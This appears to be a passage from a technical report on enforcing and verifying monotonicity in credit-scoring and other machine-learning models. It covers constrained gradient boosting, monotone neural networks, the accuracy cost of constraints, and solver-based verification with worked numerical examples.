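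*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, reports less favourable results for the explainable boosting machine. It rates models with the Elo system used for chess players. After tuning, the explainable boosting machine scored 1292 and LightGBM, a popular tree ensemble, scored 1532. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM would win about 80% of their comparisons, though the ratings don't measure the margin of each win.

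The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data. When Koike predicted bicycle rentals, an explainable boosting machine had an error of 99.8 without pair terms and 49.4 with them, while a tree ensemble had an error of 40.6. On datasets about income and diabetes, pair terms made almost no difference. A lender should therefore try a model without them first, since it may be able to prove monotonicity easily and lose little accuracy.

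There is less evidence on whether people trust a readable model too much. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of public policy tasks in which readable models were not inherently easier to explain. This result casts doubt on the advantage of readable models, but doesn't show whether users overlook the models' faults.

A reviewer can easily think of a reason for almost any curve. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but accept that either jump could be an accident of the data. A reviewer who writes down the expected direction of each curve before seeing it is less likely to explain away a fault.

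## Training a model under constraints

A lender can specify in the training software whether each input should raise or lower the model's output. Some training methods guarantee that the finished model follows these constraints, while others only make this more likely.

### Refusing a split

In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. The three dominant libraries, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, let a modeller mark a numerical input as increasing or decreasing, or leave it free. XGBoost and LightGBM then keep every tree monotone in the marked inputs. This makes the whole model monotone in those inputs, because if no tree's value falls when missed payments rise, the sum of the trees can't fall either.

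A tree grows by splitting a group of training cases in two. If a split on a marked input would give the two new groups values in the wrong order, the library rejects it and looks for another. According to the *Monotonic Constraints* page, XGBoost's faster training methods consider only a limited number of splits and may find none that the constraint permits. The tree then stays shallower than it needs to be. The remedy is to let the library consider more splits.

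This would have prevented the fault in the example model. Above 90% credit use, tree B's value falls from 25 to 10 at the second missed payment, so the library would reject that split. Everyone in the band would then share one end point, or leaf. If the leaf takes the average of the two old values, weighted by the number of people with each, its value is

0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5.

Adding tree A's points gives the repaired row:

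| Credit use above 90% | No missed payments | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants | 3.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Points before | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Points after | 33.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Decision before | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Decision after | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

The newly refused applicants are those with two or more missed payments, and the share of applicants refused rises from 1% to 1.5%. Nobody gains approval, because applicants with one missed payment drop only 1.5 points and stay above the limit of 42.

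The smaller repair from the first section, raising tree B's last value to 15, also makes the model monotone. But tree B itself still falls from 25 to 15, so a library that constrains each tree separately would never produce this model. The guarantee therefore reduces flexibility somewhat, because it excludes models that are monotone overall but contain trees that are not.

### Passing bounds to later leaves

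Even if the libraries reject each bad split, a later split can break the order set by an earlier one. Suppose a tree first separates people with few missed payments, whose predicted risk is 0.3, from people with many, whose predicted risk is 0.6. If it then splits the first group by credit use, one of the new leaves could have a predicted risk above 0.6. The libraries prevent this by limiting the predicted risk of the leaves that grow from each side.

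LightGBM's standard method uses the midpoint, here 0.45, as a limit. Every later leaf on the first side must stay at or below it, and every later leaf on the second side must stay at or above it. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows that this is safe but stricter than necessary. To adapt the paper's example to credit, suppose the tree next splits the people with many missed payments into 0.5 for low credit use and 0.8 for high. If the true risk for people with few missed payments and high credit use is 0.7, the tree could safely predict 0.7, because the same people would get 0.8 if they missed more payments. The midpoint method caps their prediction at 0.45.

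The first alternative to the midpoint method caps predictions at the lowest value anywhere on the other side of the split, which is 0.5. The second compares only leaves that two people could reach if they differed only in the constrained input. This raises the cap to 0.8, so the tree can predict 0.7. LightGBM now offers both, as "intermediate" and "advanced", but still defaults to the midpoint method, which, according to its documentation, "over-constrains the predictions".

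A lender may gain little by switching methods. Auguste and colleagues used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The best version they tried reduced the prediction error by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% near the point where error was lowest. They expect larger gains with bigger trees. All three methods give the same guarantee, so the choice affects only accuracy and training time.

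CatBoost uses symmetric trees, which apply the same condition at every branch on a level. Tree B couldn't have its shape in CatBoost, because a condition on missed payments would have to apply in every band of credit use. Koklev reports that CatBoost also adjusts the leaf values in each round of training to keep the whole model monotone. According to the CatBoost documentation, the algorithm "forces" the model never to move in the wrong direction, so this method, too, is meant to guarantee monotonicity.

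These guarantees have exceptions. LightGBM can put a small linear model in each leaf instead of a constant. According to its documentation, it then enforces the constraint when choosing splits but not when fitting the linear models, so predictions within a leaf can move in the wrong direction. LightGBM also can't constrain a categorical input, such as type of housing, so a lender who wants to impose an order on the categories would first have to convert them to ordered numbers.

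### Neural networks that cannot break the rule

A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the values from the layer before and applies a fixed curve, called an activation function, to each sum. If no weight is negative and the activation function never falls, raising an input cannot lower any later value, including the output. Modellers usually keep the weights from being negative by squaring them or taking their absolute values. If an input should lower the output, they reverse the input's sign first.

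Some inputs have no required direction of effect. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), Runje and Shankaranarayana's 2023 design leaves the weights on these inputs free in the first layer and restricts all weights in later layers.

Restricting a network to positive weights guarantees monotonicity but can exclude too many models. The most popular activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so its slope can only increase. Adding up such functions with positive weights gives another function whose slope can only increase. The network therefore could not learn that risk rises sharply with the first missed payment and levels off after the third.

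Older designs used S-shaped activation functions, which flatten at both ends. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* explains that networks using these functions are hard to train, because the flat parts give the training algorithm almost no slope to follow, and that their output can never leave a fixed range. Runje and Shankaranarayana combined ReLU with its mirror image, whose slope can only decrease, and a third, bounded function. Together they can produce shapes such as max(0, min(*x*, 1)), which stays at 0, rises to 1 and then stays there.

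The 2025 paper proves that the third function is unnecessary, because a network with three hidden layers that alternates the other two can match any increasing function at any finite set of points. An ordinary ReLU network with four layers of zero or negative weights can do the same. Each layer reverses the direction of the input's effect on the output, and an even number of reversals restores it.

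*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026) describes the Max-Monotone Network, which uses maximums and minimums to produce a similar variety of shapes. Most branches of the network compute several sums with non-negative weights, keep the largest and pass it through a small monotone network. The output is the smallest branch result. If every input rises or stays the same, so do the sums, the maximums and the output, which gives a short proof of monotonicity. The paper also proves that the design can approximate monotone functions as closely as desired.

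Lattices are more like the nine-cell table. A lattice stores an output at each point of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone if the stored values never fall from one grid point to the next in the constrained direction, so training only has to respect a list of inequalities between neighbours. If the lender stored the nine totals this way, the pair 45 and 40 would break one inequality. The closest values that satisfy it, counting the first cell twice because it holds twice as many applicants, are both

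(2 × 45 + 40) ÷ 3 ≈ 43.3.

A lattice model stores a value for every combination of grid points, so with 20 inputs it needs about a million values, even with only two grid points per input. "Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions" (You et al., 2017) avoids this by combining many small lattices into deeper networks, which still guarantee monotonicity.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, use monotone networks to make a model's output easy to bound. Their model subtracts a second monotone network from a first, so its output can both rise and fall as an input increases. For any range of inputs, the output can't exceed the first network's value at the top of the range minus the second's value at the bottom. Reversing the two ends gives a lower limit. Two runs of the model are therefore enough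 to bound its output, which would suit a threshold rule such as a maximum insulin dose.

The bounds may be too wide to prove anything. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example of a function that stays between 0 and 1. Its bounds are −2 and 2 when it is written as one difference, and −1 and 1 when it is written as another. They therefore penalise wide bounds during training. They tested the method on mathematical functions and physical systems such as a pendulum, where it predicted almost as well as an ordinary network.

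### Penalties

A modeller can add a penalty to the prediction error whenever the output moves the wrong way, instead of restricting the model's form. Modellers usually apply this penalty at the training cases, and *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* warns that the output may still move the wrong way elsewhere. This is a serious weakness for credit models, because faults tend to appear where records are scarce.

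In 2022, Chen and Ye reduced the problem with monotonic neural additive models. They measure the slope of each input's curve at evenly spaced points across its range, whether or not there are any borrowers nearby. The penalty is the sum of

max(0, −slope)²

over those points, so only downward slopes count. Training starts without the penalty and repeats with a heavier one each time until the violations disappear. A second penalty covers pairwise monotonicity, by comparing the slopes of two curves such as those for severe and mild lateness.

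An even grid is practical only because each curve has one input. The method Chen and Ye adapted, which is for general networks, draws 1,024 random points at each training step and requires separate verification of the finished network. Chen and Ye skip this verification and describe monotonicity as "strictly satisfied", provided that the curves are smooth enough.

The condition about smoothness matters. Take the curve

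*f*(*x*) = sin(2π*x*)/π − *x*.

The curve falls by 1 from each whole number to the next, but its slope is exactly 1 at every whole number, so a penalty measured only at those points would be zero. The networks Chen and Ye used were too small to oscillate like this, and a finer grid would expose the oscillation, but a small dip between grid points could still go undetected. The penalty they used in practice also doesn't start to grow until a slope is below −0.00001, so it allows very slight declines.

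Training therefore pushes their models towards being monotone, and they probably are, or very nearly. A lender can get a guarantee by adding a check. For a count such as missed payments, comparing the curve's values at neighbouring whole numbers is enough to establish whether the model is monotone. For a continuous input, the lender needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change between grid points.

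### The price of monotonicity

A constraint may rule out the most accurate model. Koklev measured any resulting loss of accuracy on five public datasets by training models with and without constraints in XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Koklev defines the "price of monotonicity" as the percentage by which adding the constraints lowers AUC, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.784 is a price of 2%.

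In this paired design, both models in each comparison had the same training and test cases, the same inputs and the same candidate settings. To measure uncertainty, Koklev drew 1,000 new samples from the test cases and scored both models on each one. An unusually easy sample would raise both scores, so it would have little effect on the difference between them.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | AUC lost, by library | AUC lost with every direction reversed (XGBoost) |
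|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0% to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | About 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | 2.5% |

The constraints reduced performance by almost nothing on the two largest datasets. Performance fell most on the Polish companies dataset, which had by far the most constraints. The German dataset was much smaller but had only four constraints, and its drop in performance was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that the number of constraints relative to the amount of data matters more than the amount of data alone, though five datasets are too few to establish this.

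If a model starts with an AUC of 0.90, losing 2.9% of it to the constraints raises the share of pairs ranked wrongly from 10% to 12.6%, an increase of about a quarter. The Polish models also gave worse probabilities, with the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) rising by about 13%. This would matter to a bank that uses the probabilities to set capital, even if the ranking were good enough for approvals.

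Koklev constrained only inputs whose effect has a clear economic direction, checked those directions on the training data, and left doubtful inputs such as age unconstrained. The small losses in predictive performance therefore apply to constraints that mostly agree with the data. A lender that must impose a direction its own data contradicts would probably lose more.

The last column of the table shows the results when Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints. The average loss was 8.6%, against 0.9% for XGBoost with the correct directions. This confirms that the original directions were broadly right, but the test reversed all 41 together, so a single mistake could go unnoticed. On the German data, even reversing every constraint had no statistically clear effect, so a lender with few records can't rely on a drop in accuracy to reveal a wrong direction.

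### Whose predicted risk changes

Two models with nearly the same AUC can give the same person different predictions. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) used loans from Lending Club, a US platform through which people lent to one another, to compare XGBoost models with and without constraints. The constraints pulled predictions towards the average, lowering high predicted risks and raising low ones.

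Predicted risk fell more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which narrowed the gap between the groups and explains the lost accuracy. In an article for general readers, two of the researchers report that predicted risk rose for some borrowers first rated as low risk, often younger people with higher incomes (de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*). They put the loss of accuracy in the second decimal place. This loss is larger than the one Koklev found on loans from the same platform, perhaps because the two studies constrained different inputs.

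Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit, but this depends on where the lender sets its limit. About 20% of the Lending Club borrowers in Koklev's data defaulted. If a lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 30%, pulling predictions towards 20% can only move applicants from refusal to approval. If the limit is 10%, the same pull moves some applicants from 9% to 11%, and they lose their loans. Where the lender charges more for higher risk, safe borrowers may also pay more without anyone being refused.

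The data also come only from people who received a loan, since nobody else could repay or default. The data therefore contain no direct evidence of whether applicants the platform rejected would have repaid.

### Wrong directions and missing values

The software enforces whatever direction it receives. *Monotonicity Constraints*, part of the documentation for the modelling product Driverless AI, describes an option that chooses each direction automatically from the correlation between the input and the outcome. In the pneumonia records described earlier, the correlation would suggest that asthma protects patients, so the software could guarantee that asthma never raised the predicted risk.

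Clerical mistakes can have the same effect. In LightGBM, the modeller lists the directions in the same order as the inputs. If someone later inserts a column near the start without updating the list, the directions that follow apply to the wrong inputs. XGBoost lets modellers assign directions by input name instead, which is safer, but it leaves any input they omit unconstrained.

The modeller must also decide how to treat missing values. By default, CatBoost treats a missing value as lower than every recorded one. If predicted risk must rise with missed payments, the model then has to rate an applicant with no payment record as at least as safe as someone who has never missed a payment. An applicant could therefore improve their score by hiding a bad record, even though the model is monotone over all recorded values.

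### Linked inputs

When two inputs carry the same information and the lender constrains only one, the model can obey that constraint and use the other input to undo its effect. Caruana, who worked on the pneumonia model, explains this subtler failure in *Monotone models*, an online discussion started by a user called Garve.

Suppose a lender has two copies of the missed-payments count under different names, and the training data contain the false drop at the second missed payment. An additive model could learn these points:

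| Missed payments | Constrained copy | Free copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two | 20 | −15 | 5 |

The constrained curve rises at every step. A proof of monotonicity in that input would succeed because it holds the other copy fixed. But when a real applicant misses another payment, both inputs change, and their combined contribution falls from 10 to 5. In practice the second input is more likely to be a near-copy, such as the number of payments over 30 days late, which makes the problem harder to spot.

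Caruana and the other developers of explainable boosting machines almost always recommend training without constraints and editing the curves afterwards. In this example, an unconstrained model might split the pattern evenly between the two copies, giving each a curve of 0, 5, 2.5. A reviewer could see that both curves fall and correct them. Garve objects that editing changes the model's output after it has learned from the data, and argues that users should deal with correlated inputs themselves.

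Editing seems better for finding the fault, but it works only if a person can read the model. Caruana accepts that constraints during training are the best choice when every input needs one, and one user in a regulated business said that every input did. A lender using a large tree ensemble should at least constrain all inputs that measure the same thing, or keep only one of them.

### Steps after the model

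A guarantee about the model may not cover the number the lender finally uses. Many lenders calibrate their scores, converting them into probabilities that match past default rates. Calibration preserves monotonicity if it applies a single curve that never falls, but may not if it uses separate curves for different groups.

Monotonicity has to hold for the whole process, from the applicant's record to the decision. A lender might convert each of the repaired model's points into 0.5 percentage points of default risk for people with at most one missed payment, and 0.4 for everyone else. With credit use above 90%, one missed payment then gives 43.5 × 0.5 ≈ 21.8%, and two give 53.5 × 0.4 = 21.4%. The estimated risk again falls with the second missed payment, in the same row as before, although the model itself is still monotone. Business rules can cause the same fault, for example if the lender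 deducts points for customers on a repayment plan and offers the plan only after a second missed payment.

### Rules about several inputs

The boosting libraries accept one direction per input, so they can't directly express pairwise monotonicity, such as the rule that a payment over 60 days late must count at least as much as one 30 to 59 days late.

The lender can sometimes solve this by replacing the separate counts of mild and serious late payments with the number of payments at least 30 days late and the number at least 60 days late. A new mild late payment raises only the first number, while a new serious one raises both. If the model is monotone in both numbers, a new serious late payment must add at least as much risk as a new mild one, whatever the borrower's earlier record. Ordinary monotonicity constraints on the two numbers therefore guarantee strong pairwise monotonicity.

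A similar solution works for linked inputs such as balance and credit use. When a borrower with a fixed limit owes more, both inputs rise, so constraining both is enough. This also excludes some acceptable models, in which one input lowers the prediction slightly but the other raises it by more.

A lender can enforce a rule about the level of the output, such as refusing everyone with two missed payments and credit use above 90%, by applying it after the model. Redefining inputs doesn't help with rules of this kind. With this rule added to the original example model, the lender would refuse the applicants with 40 points in the bottom row, and every decision would be monotone without retraining, though the points would still be out of order.

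## Proving that a trained model has the property

A lender can constrain a model only while training it. Formal verification can give the same kind of guarantee for a model that is already in use or came from a vendor. It is also useful for checking constrained models, since someone may have listed the constraint directions in the wrong order.

### Searching for a counterexample

Nobody can run a model on every possible applicant. A verifier instead tries to show that no applicant breaks the property, in four steps:

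1. State the property, for instance that another missed payment never lowers the risk points.
2. Negate it, which gives the claim that some applicant would get fewer points after missing more payments.
3. Write the model as a formula, and combine it with the negated property and the limits of the input domain.
4. Have a solver search for values that satisfy the combined formula.

Any values the solver finds are a counterexample. If it establishes that there are none, the property holds on the whole domain.

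Decision trees are easy to write as formulas because each condition becomes an "if, then, otherwise". For the example model, with *m* missed payments and credit use *u*, the two trees are:

*A*(*m*) = 10 if *m* < 1, otherwise 20 if *m* < 2, otherwise 30

*B*(*m*, *u*) = 0 if *u* ≤ 50%, otherwise 10 if *u* ≤ 90%, otherwise 25 if *m* < 2, otherwise 10

The total *f* is *A* + *B*, and the solver looks for values with *m* ≤ *m*′ and *f*(*m*, *u*) > *f*(*m*′, *u*).

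Kumar used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical reasoning with arithmetic and can rule out whole regions at once. Here it could find a counterexample as follows. Tree A never falls as *m* rises, so the total can fall only where tree B does. Tree B falls only above 90% credit use, when *m* goes from below 2 to 2 or more, and it then falls by 15 points. Over the same change, tree A rises by 20 points if *m* started at 0, but by only 10 if *m* started at 1. The counterexample is therefore *m* = 1, *m*′ = 2 and any credit use above 90%, such as 95%, where the total drops from 45 to 40.

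If the lender changes the faulty 10-point leaf in tree B to 18, tree B falls by 7 points where tree A rises by at least 10, so no values satisfy the formula. The bottom row of the table becomes 35, 45 and 48, and the model is provably monotone in missed payments.

### Checking one tree at a time

Tree B's output still falls from 25 to 18 in the repaired model. A validator who checked the trees separately would find that tree A passes and tree B fails, and could not tell from this whether the total ever falls. If every tree passes, as when a boosting library constrains each one, the whole model is monotone. But a model can also be monotone even if some of its trees fail.

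The shortcut of checking each tree separately is worth trying because it is much faster. A direct check of monotonicity compares two outputs of the same model, so it needs two copies of the whole ensemble in one formula. For an ensemble of 100 trees, Kumar's direct check took 480 seconds, while the separate checks took 0.6 seconds in total. He had trained this ensemble under constraints that keep each tree monotone. An ensemble trained without such constraints will probably contain trees that fail, and the validator then has to run the slower check.

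### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier may report that a property is true, false or undecided. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two terms researchers use to judge these answers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true.

The tree-by-tree check is sound, meaning that it never passes a model that is not monotone. It is not complete, because it cannot confirm that the repaired model is monotone. A random test that reports "monotone" whenever it finds no violation is complete, since it passes every monotone model, but it can also pass models that are not monotone. With 100 applicants, it would wrongly pass the original example model about 37% of the time. A firm that offers a proof to a regulator needs a sound verifier. Incompleteness is less serious because it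 can only leave a monotone model unproved.

For tree ensembles and properties like these, an SMT solver is sound and complete in exact arithmetic and always terminates, but it may take too long on a large model.

### Kumar's earthquake models

Kumar's study comes from geotechnical engineering, but it gives an unusually full account of how verification works on ordinary tree ensembles. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, 42% of which slid sideways by more than 0.3 metres. The models predict sliding from four inputs: the depth of groundwater, the distance to an open edge, the slope, and the peak strength of shaking as a fraction of gravity (*g*).

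Kumar wrote four rules that a sensible model should obey:

- **Groundwater:** if groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, do not predict sliding.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** more than 2.5 kilometres from an open edge, with shaking below 0.35 *g*, do not predict sliding.
- **Flat ground:** the same as the distance rule, but only where the slope is below 0.1%.

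Any model that obeys the distance rule also obeys the flat-ground rule. Kumar included the flat-ground rule to see whether a model that broke the distance rule would also fail where sliding was least plausible.

He verified five models, two of them tree ensembles and three of them additive models with pair terms:

| Model | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
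| Ensemble, unconstrained | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | 82.5% |
| Ensemble, three inputs constrained | Fails | Proved | Fails | Fails | 69.3% |
| Additive, unconstrained | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | 80.1% |
| Additive, shaking constrained | Fails | Proved | Fails | Fails | 70.5% |
| Additive, all inputs constrained | Fails | Proved | Proved | Proved | 67.2% |

None of the models satisfies all four rules. The last one comes close, and without verification an engineer might have assumed that constraining every input was enough to satisfy them all.

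A model that never predicted sliding would be right at about 58% of sites. The unconstrained ensemble beats that baseline by 24.5 percentage points and the constrained one by 11.3, so the constraints removed more than half of the ensemble's advantage over the baseline.

To see whether other settings would do better, Kumar trained 33 versions with different tree depths, numbers of trees and numbers of pair terms. Accuracy was 74.0% to 84.2% for the 16 unconstrained versions and 67.2% to 70.5% for the 17 constrained ones. No version was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. But in this comparison Kumar tested compliance rather than proving it, and only for the shaking rule. He checked whether predicted risk ever fell as shaking increased in 120 sampled site profiles. The constrained versions passed on every profile, while the unconstrained ones failed on nearly all of them.

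### What the solver found that a search missed

Kumar also compared the solver with brute force. He ran the unconstrained ensemble on a grid of 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs, of which more than 32 million fell under the distance rule. This took 184 seconds and found no violation of the rule, whereas the solver found one in 0.19 seconds.

The grid missed it because the violations lie on almost flat ground in a strip 5 metres wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from an open edge, and neighbouring grid points are about 17 metres apart. If there are no violations elsewhere, the same model would have passed with a limit of 2.51 kilometres. An engineer could reasonably decide that the limit was slightly too strict and leave the model alone, but would need the counterexample to know that there was a decision to make.

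SHAP helped less with the groundwater rule. At the site described earlier, where it ranked groundwater last, the SHAP values in log-odds were 1.67 for distance, 0.61 for shaking, 0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater. The groundwater value has the right sign, since deep water should lower the risk, but it is far too small to outweigh the others. Kumar reports this ranking for a single counterexample, which doesn't show how often SHAP ranks the crucial input last.

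SHAP did better on the shaking rule. A plot of SHAP values across many sites dropped between 0.42 *g* and 0.52 *g*, and the solver found a counterexample over the same range. An engineer could have found this fault from the plot, but after retraining, a plot without the drop would not have proved that the fault was gone.

### What carries over to credit

Lenders use the same kinds of model, so they can use Kumar's procedure with different rules. A lender could replace the groundwater rule with one that refuses every applicant with two or more missed payments, and the solver would treat it the same way.

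The loss of accuracy probably doesn't carry over. Koklev found that monotone constraints reduced AUC by less than 3% on five credit datasets, and hardly at all on the largest. The difference between AUC and accuracy can't explain the whole gap. Kumar's data come from one earthquake in which shaking varied only from about 0.33 *g* to 0.57 *g*. Shaking may therefore have partly stood in for location, and the unconstrained models may have gained accuracy from local patterns that the constraints ruled out.

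Verification may also be slower for models with more inputs, because Kumar's models have only four. Even with four, one check on an additive model took 1,331 seconds, because the model's curves and heat maps turned into more than 26,000 conditions. People find the additive model easier to read than the tree ensemble, but it was much slower to verify.

### Larger ensembles

Other researchers have verified larger tree ensembles, mostly for properties related to monotonicity. One such property is sensitivity. A model is sensitive to certain inputs, such as protected characteristics, if changing only those inputs can change the decision. A model that is sensitive to sex, for example, breaks a rule that requires invariance to sex.

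In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) handle ensembles of up to 800 trees with up to eight levels of conditions. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even when each tree has only one condition, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. An ensemble of one-condition trees is an additive model without pair terms. As with the scorecards described earlier, its monotonicity is easy to check, but it can be hard to tell whether an input ever changes a decision.

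Solvers often return counterexamples that look unlike any real person. Varshney and colleagues keep the search close to the data, so a lender gets an example it can show to a loan officer. If a rule allows no exceptions, the lender still has to search the rest of the domain, because finding no violation near the data doesn't prove there are none elsewhere.

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looks for sudden reversals in a model's output. In one of its examples, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one value, where the output rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Its size is found by dividing the smaller of the two changes in output by the distance between the outer inputs. In the original example model, an applicant with 95% credit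 use gets 35 points with no missed payments, 45 with one and 40 with two. The smaller change is 5 points and the outer inputs are two payments apart, so the glitch has a size of 2.5.

A monotone model has no glitches, so searching for them is more useful where a model shouldn't be monotone. Blood glucose, for example, is dangerous at both extremes, so a sensible model's predicted risk would fall and then rise gradually as glucose increases. That counts as only a small glitch, and a hospital could search for larger ones. Chandra and colleagues found a larger one in a breast cancer model they had trained themselves. As a measure of cell deformity increased slightly, the predicted chance of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

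Finding glitches is also NP-hard in general, but their tool could handle most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, with eight levels and hundreds of inputs, in about an hour and a half. That is fast enough for a model that a lender retrains every few months.

A single counterexample doesn't show how widespread a fault is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the regions of the domain in which changing the chosen inputs can shift the output by more than a set amount. The count is approximate, with a stated error and confidence, and the paper tests the method on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. The count doesn't measure the share of customers affected. In the example model, the fault involves two of the nine regions (22%) but only 1.5% of applicants.

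### Neural networks

Neural networks need different methods because their outputs change continuously. Most verifiers assume that the network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a small network whose only input is the number of missed payments *m*, from 0 to 5, treated as continuous:

*f*(*m*) = 5 × ReLU(*m* + 1) + 6 × ReLU(*m* − 2) − 8 × ReLU(*m* − 3)

Each of the three terms is a neuron, which is "on" when the value in its brackets is positive. The slope of the output is the sum of the multipliers of the neurons that are on. It is 5 up to *m* = 2, then 11 up to *m* = 3, and 3 after that. The slope is never negative, so the network is monotone even though one multiplier is negative.

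Mixed-integer linear programming can prove monotonicity. The verifier gives each neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and adds inequalities that tie these variables to *m*. A solver then finds the lowest possible slope, which is 3 here. Any result of zero or more proves monotonicity.

Another way is branch-and-bound, which starts with a rough estimate and refines it only where necessary. Over the whole range from 0 to 5, the first neuron is always on and the other two may be on or off. The worst combination would give a slope of 5 − 8 = −3, so the estimate doesn't prove that the network is monotone. That combination is impossible because it requires *m* to be above 3 but not above 2, but the rough estimate doesn't rule it out. The verifier then splits the range at 3. Below 3, the last neuron is off and the slope is at least 5. Above 3, all the neurons are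 on and the slope is 3. The slope is positive in both parts, so the network is monotone.

In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) made early use of integer programming to prove monotonicity. They trained a network with a penalty for downward slopes, checked it with a solver, and increased the penalty tenfold whenever the check failed. The check took less than 4 seconds for a network with 100 neurons in a single hidden layer. They considered exact solutions impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables, but a solver that stops early can still prove monotonicity if it has already shown that the slope can't be negative.

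For deeper networks, they proved monotonicity separately for each pair of layers. This is sufficient to show that the whole network is monotone but, as with trees, not necessary. On a large set of Lending Club loans, their certified network was 65.2% accurate, compared with 63.7% for a monotone XGBoost model.

Plotting one input at a time can fail to reveal a violation of monotonicity. One network predicted reoffending from 13 inputs, and its predicted risk should never fall when any of four of those inputs rises. For one person, separate plots of the four inputs showed no violation, but lowering several of them together raised the predicted risk.

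### Why some networks defeat the solver

In 2026, Alif and Afrin had much less success with networks that had two hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons each. In early trials, their integer program did not finish within 90 seconds per rule, even with only 80 on-off variables. A second hidden layer makes the problem harder because the slope then depends on which combinations of neurons are on. Alif and Afrin also used an ordinary workstation, whereas Liu and colleagues had a 48-core machine.

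They switched to a random search for counterexamples followed by branch-and-bound, with 30 seconds per rule. The tasks included German credit records and heart disease data from four hospitals. They could not certify any unconstrained network on any rule, including those trained with penalties and counterexamples. In those networks, violations took up less than 0.2% of the domain, but the search still found one for 63% of the rules and left the rest undecided.

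Alif and Afrin could certify only the networks that were monotone by construction. On five of the six tasks, these networks matched the AUC of unconstrained ones to within 0.01. The result for German credit, with only 1,000 people, was inconclusive. A lender that can still choose its model can therefore get a certified one more easily by using a monotone design. Alif and Afrin accept that longer runs or better verifiers might certify the other networks.

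Better verifiers exist. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026) report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with fast estimates calculated on graphics processors. Manino, Farias and colleagues (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025) note that leading verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons.

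That figure is for robustness, which usually means that small changes to a particular input don't change the decision. Near that input, most neurons stay on or stay off. Monotonicity has to hold across the whole domain, where Alif and Afrin found that almost every neuron could switch. Until 2026, the competition's standard format also couldn't express properties that apply the same network twice, as monotonicity does. The new version can, which should make it easier to test these tools on monotonicity.

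Wurm proves that checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, so some of the difficulty is unavoidable. A counterexample can be confirmed quickly, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proved the co-NP-completeness result, and Wurm gives a more direct proof.

In the proof, Wurm builds a network *g* from a list of yes-or-no conditions. The output of *g* is zero everywhere if the conditions can't all be satisfied together, and reaches 1 at some input if they can. Wurm then adds an input *t* between 0 and 1 and makes the final output ReLU(*g* − *t*). If the conditions can't all be satisfied, the final output is always zero, so it never falls. If they can, raising *t* from 0 to 1 lowers the final output from 1 to 0 at an input where *g* is 1. A fast way to check monotonicity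 would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any such list of conditions can be satisfied, and nobody has found one. The problem is probably harder still for networks with S-shaped activation functions.

These results describe the worst case, which includes networks built to encode logic problems. A trained credit model is not built that way, and a lender may find that proving the property for its own network takes seconds.

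### Rounding in the deployed model

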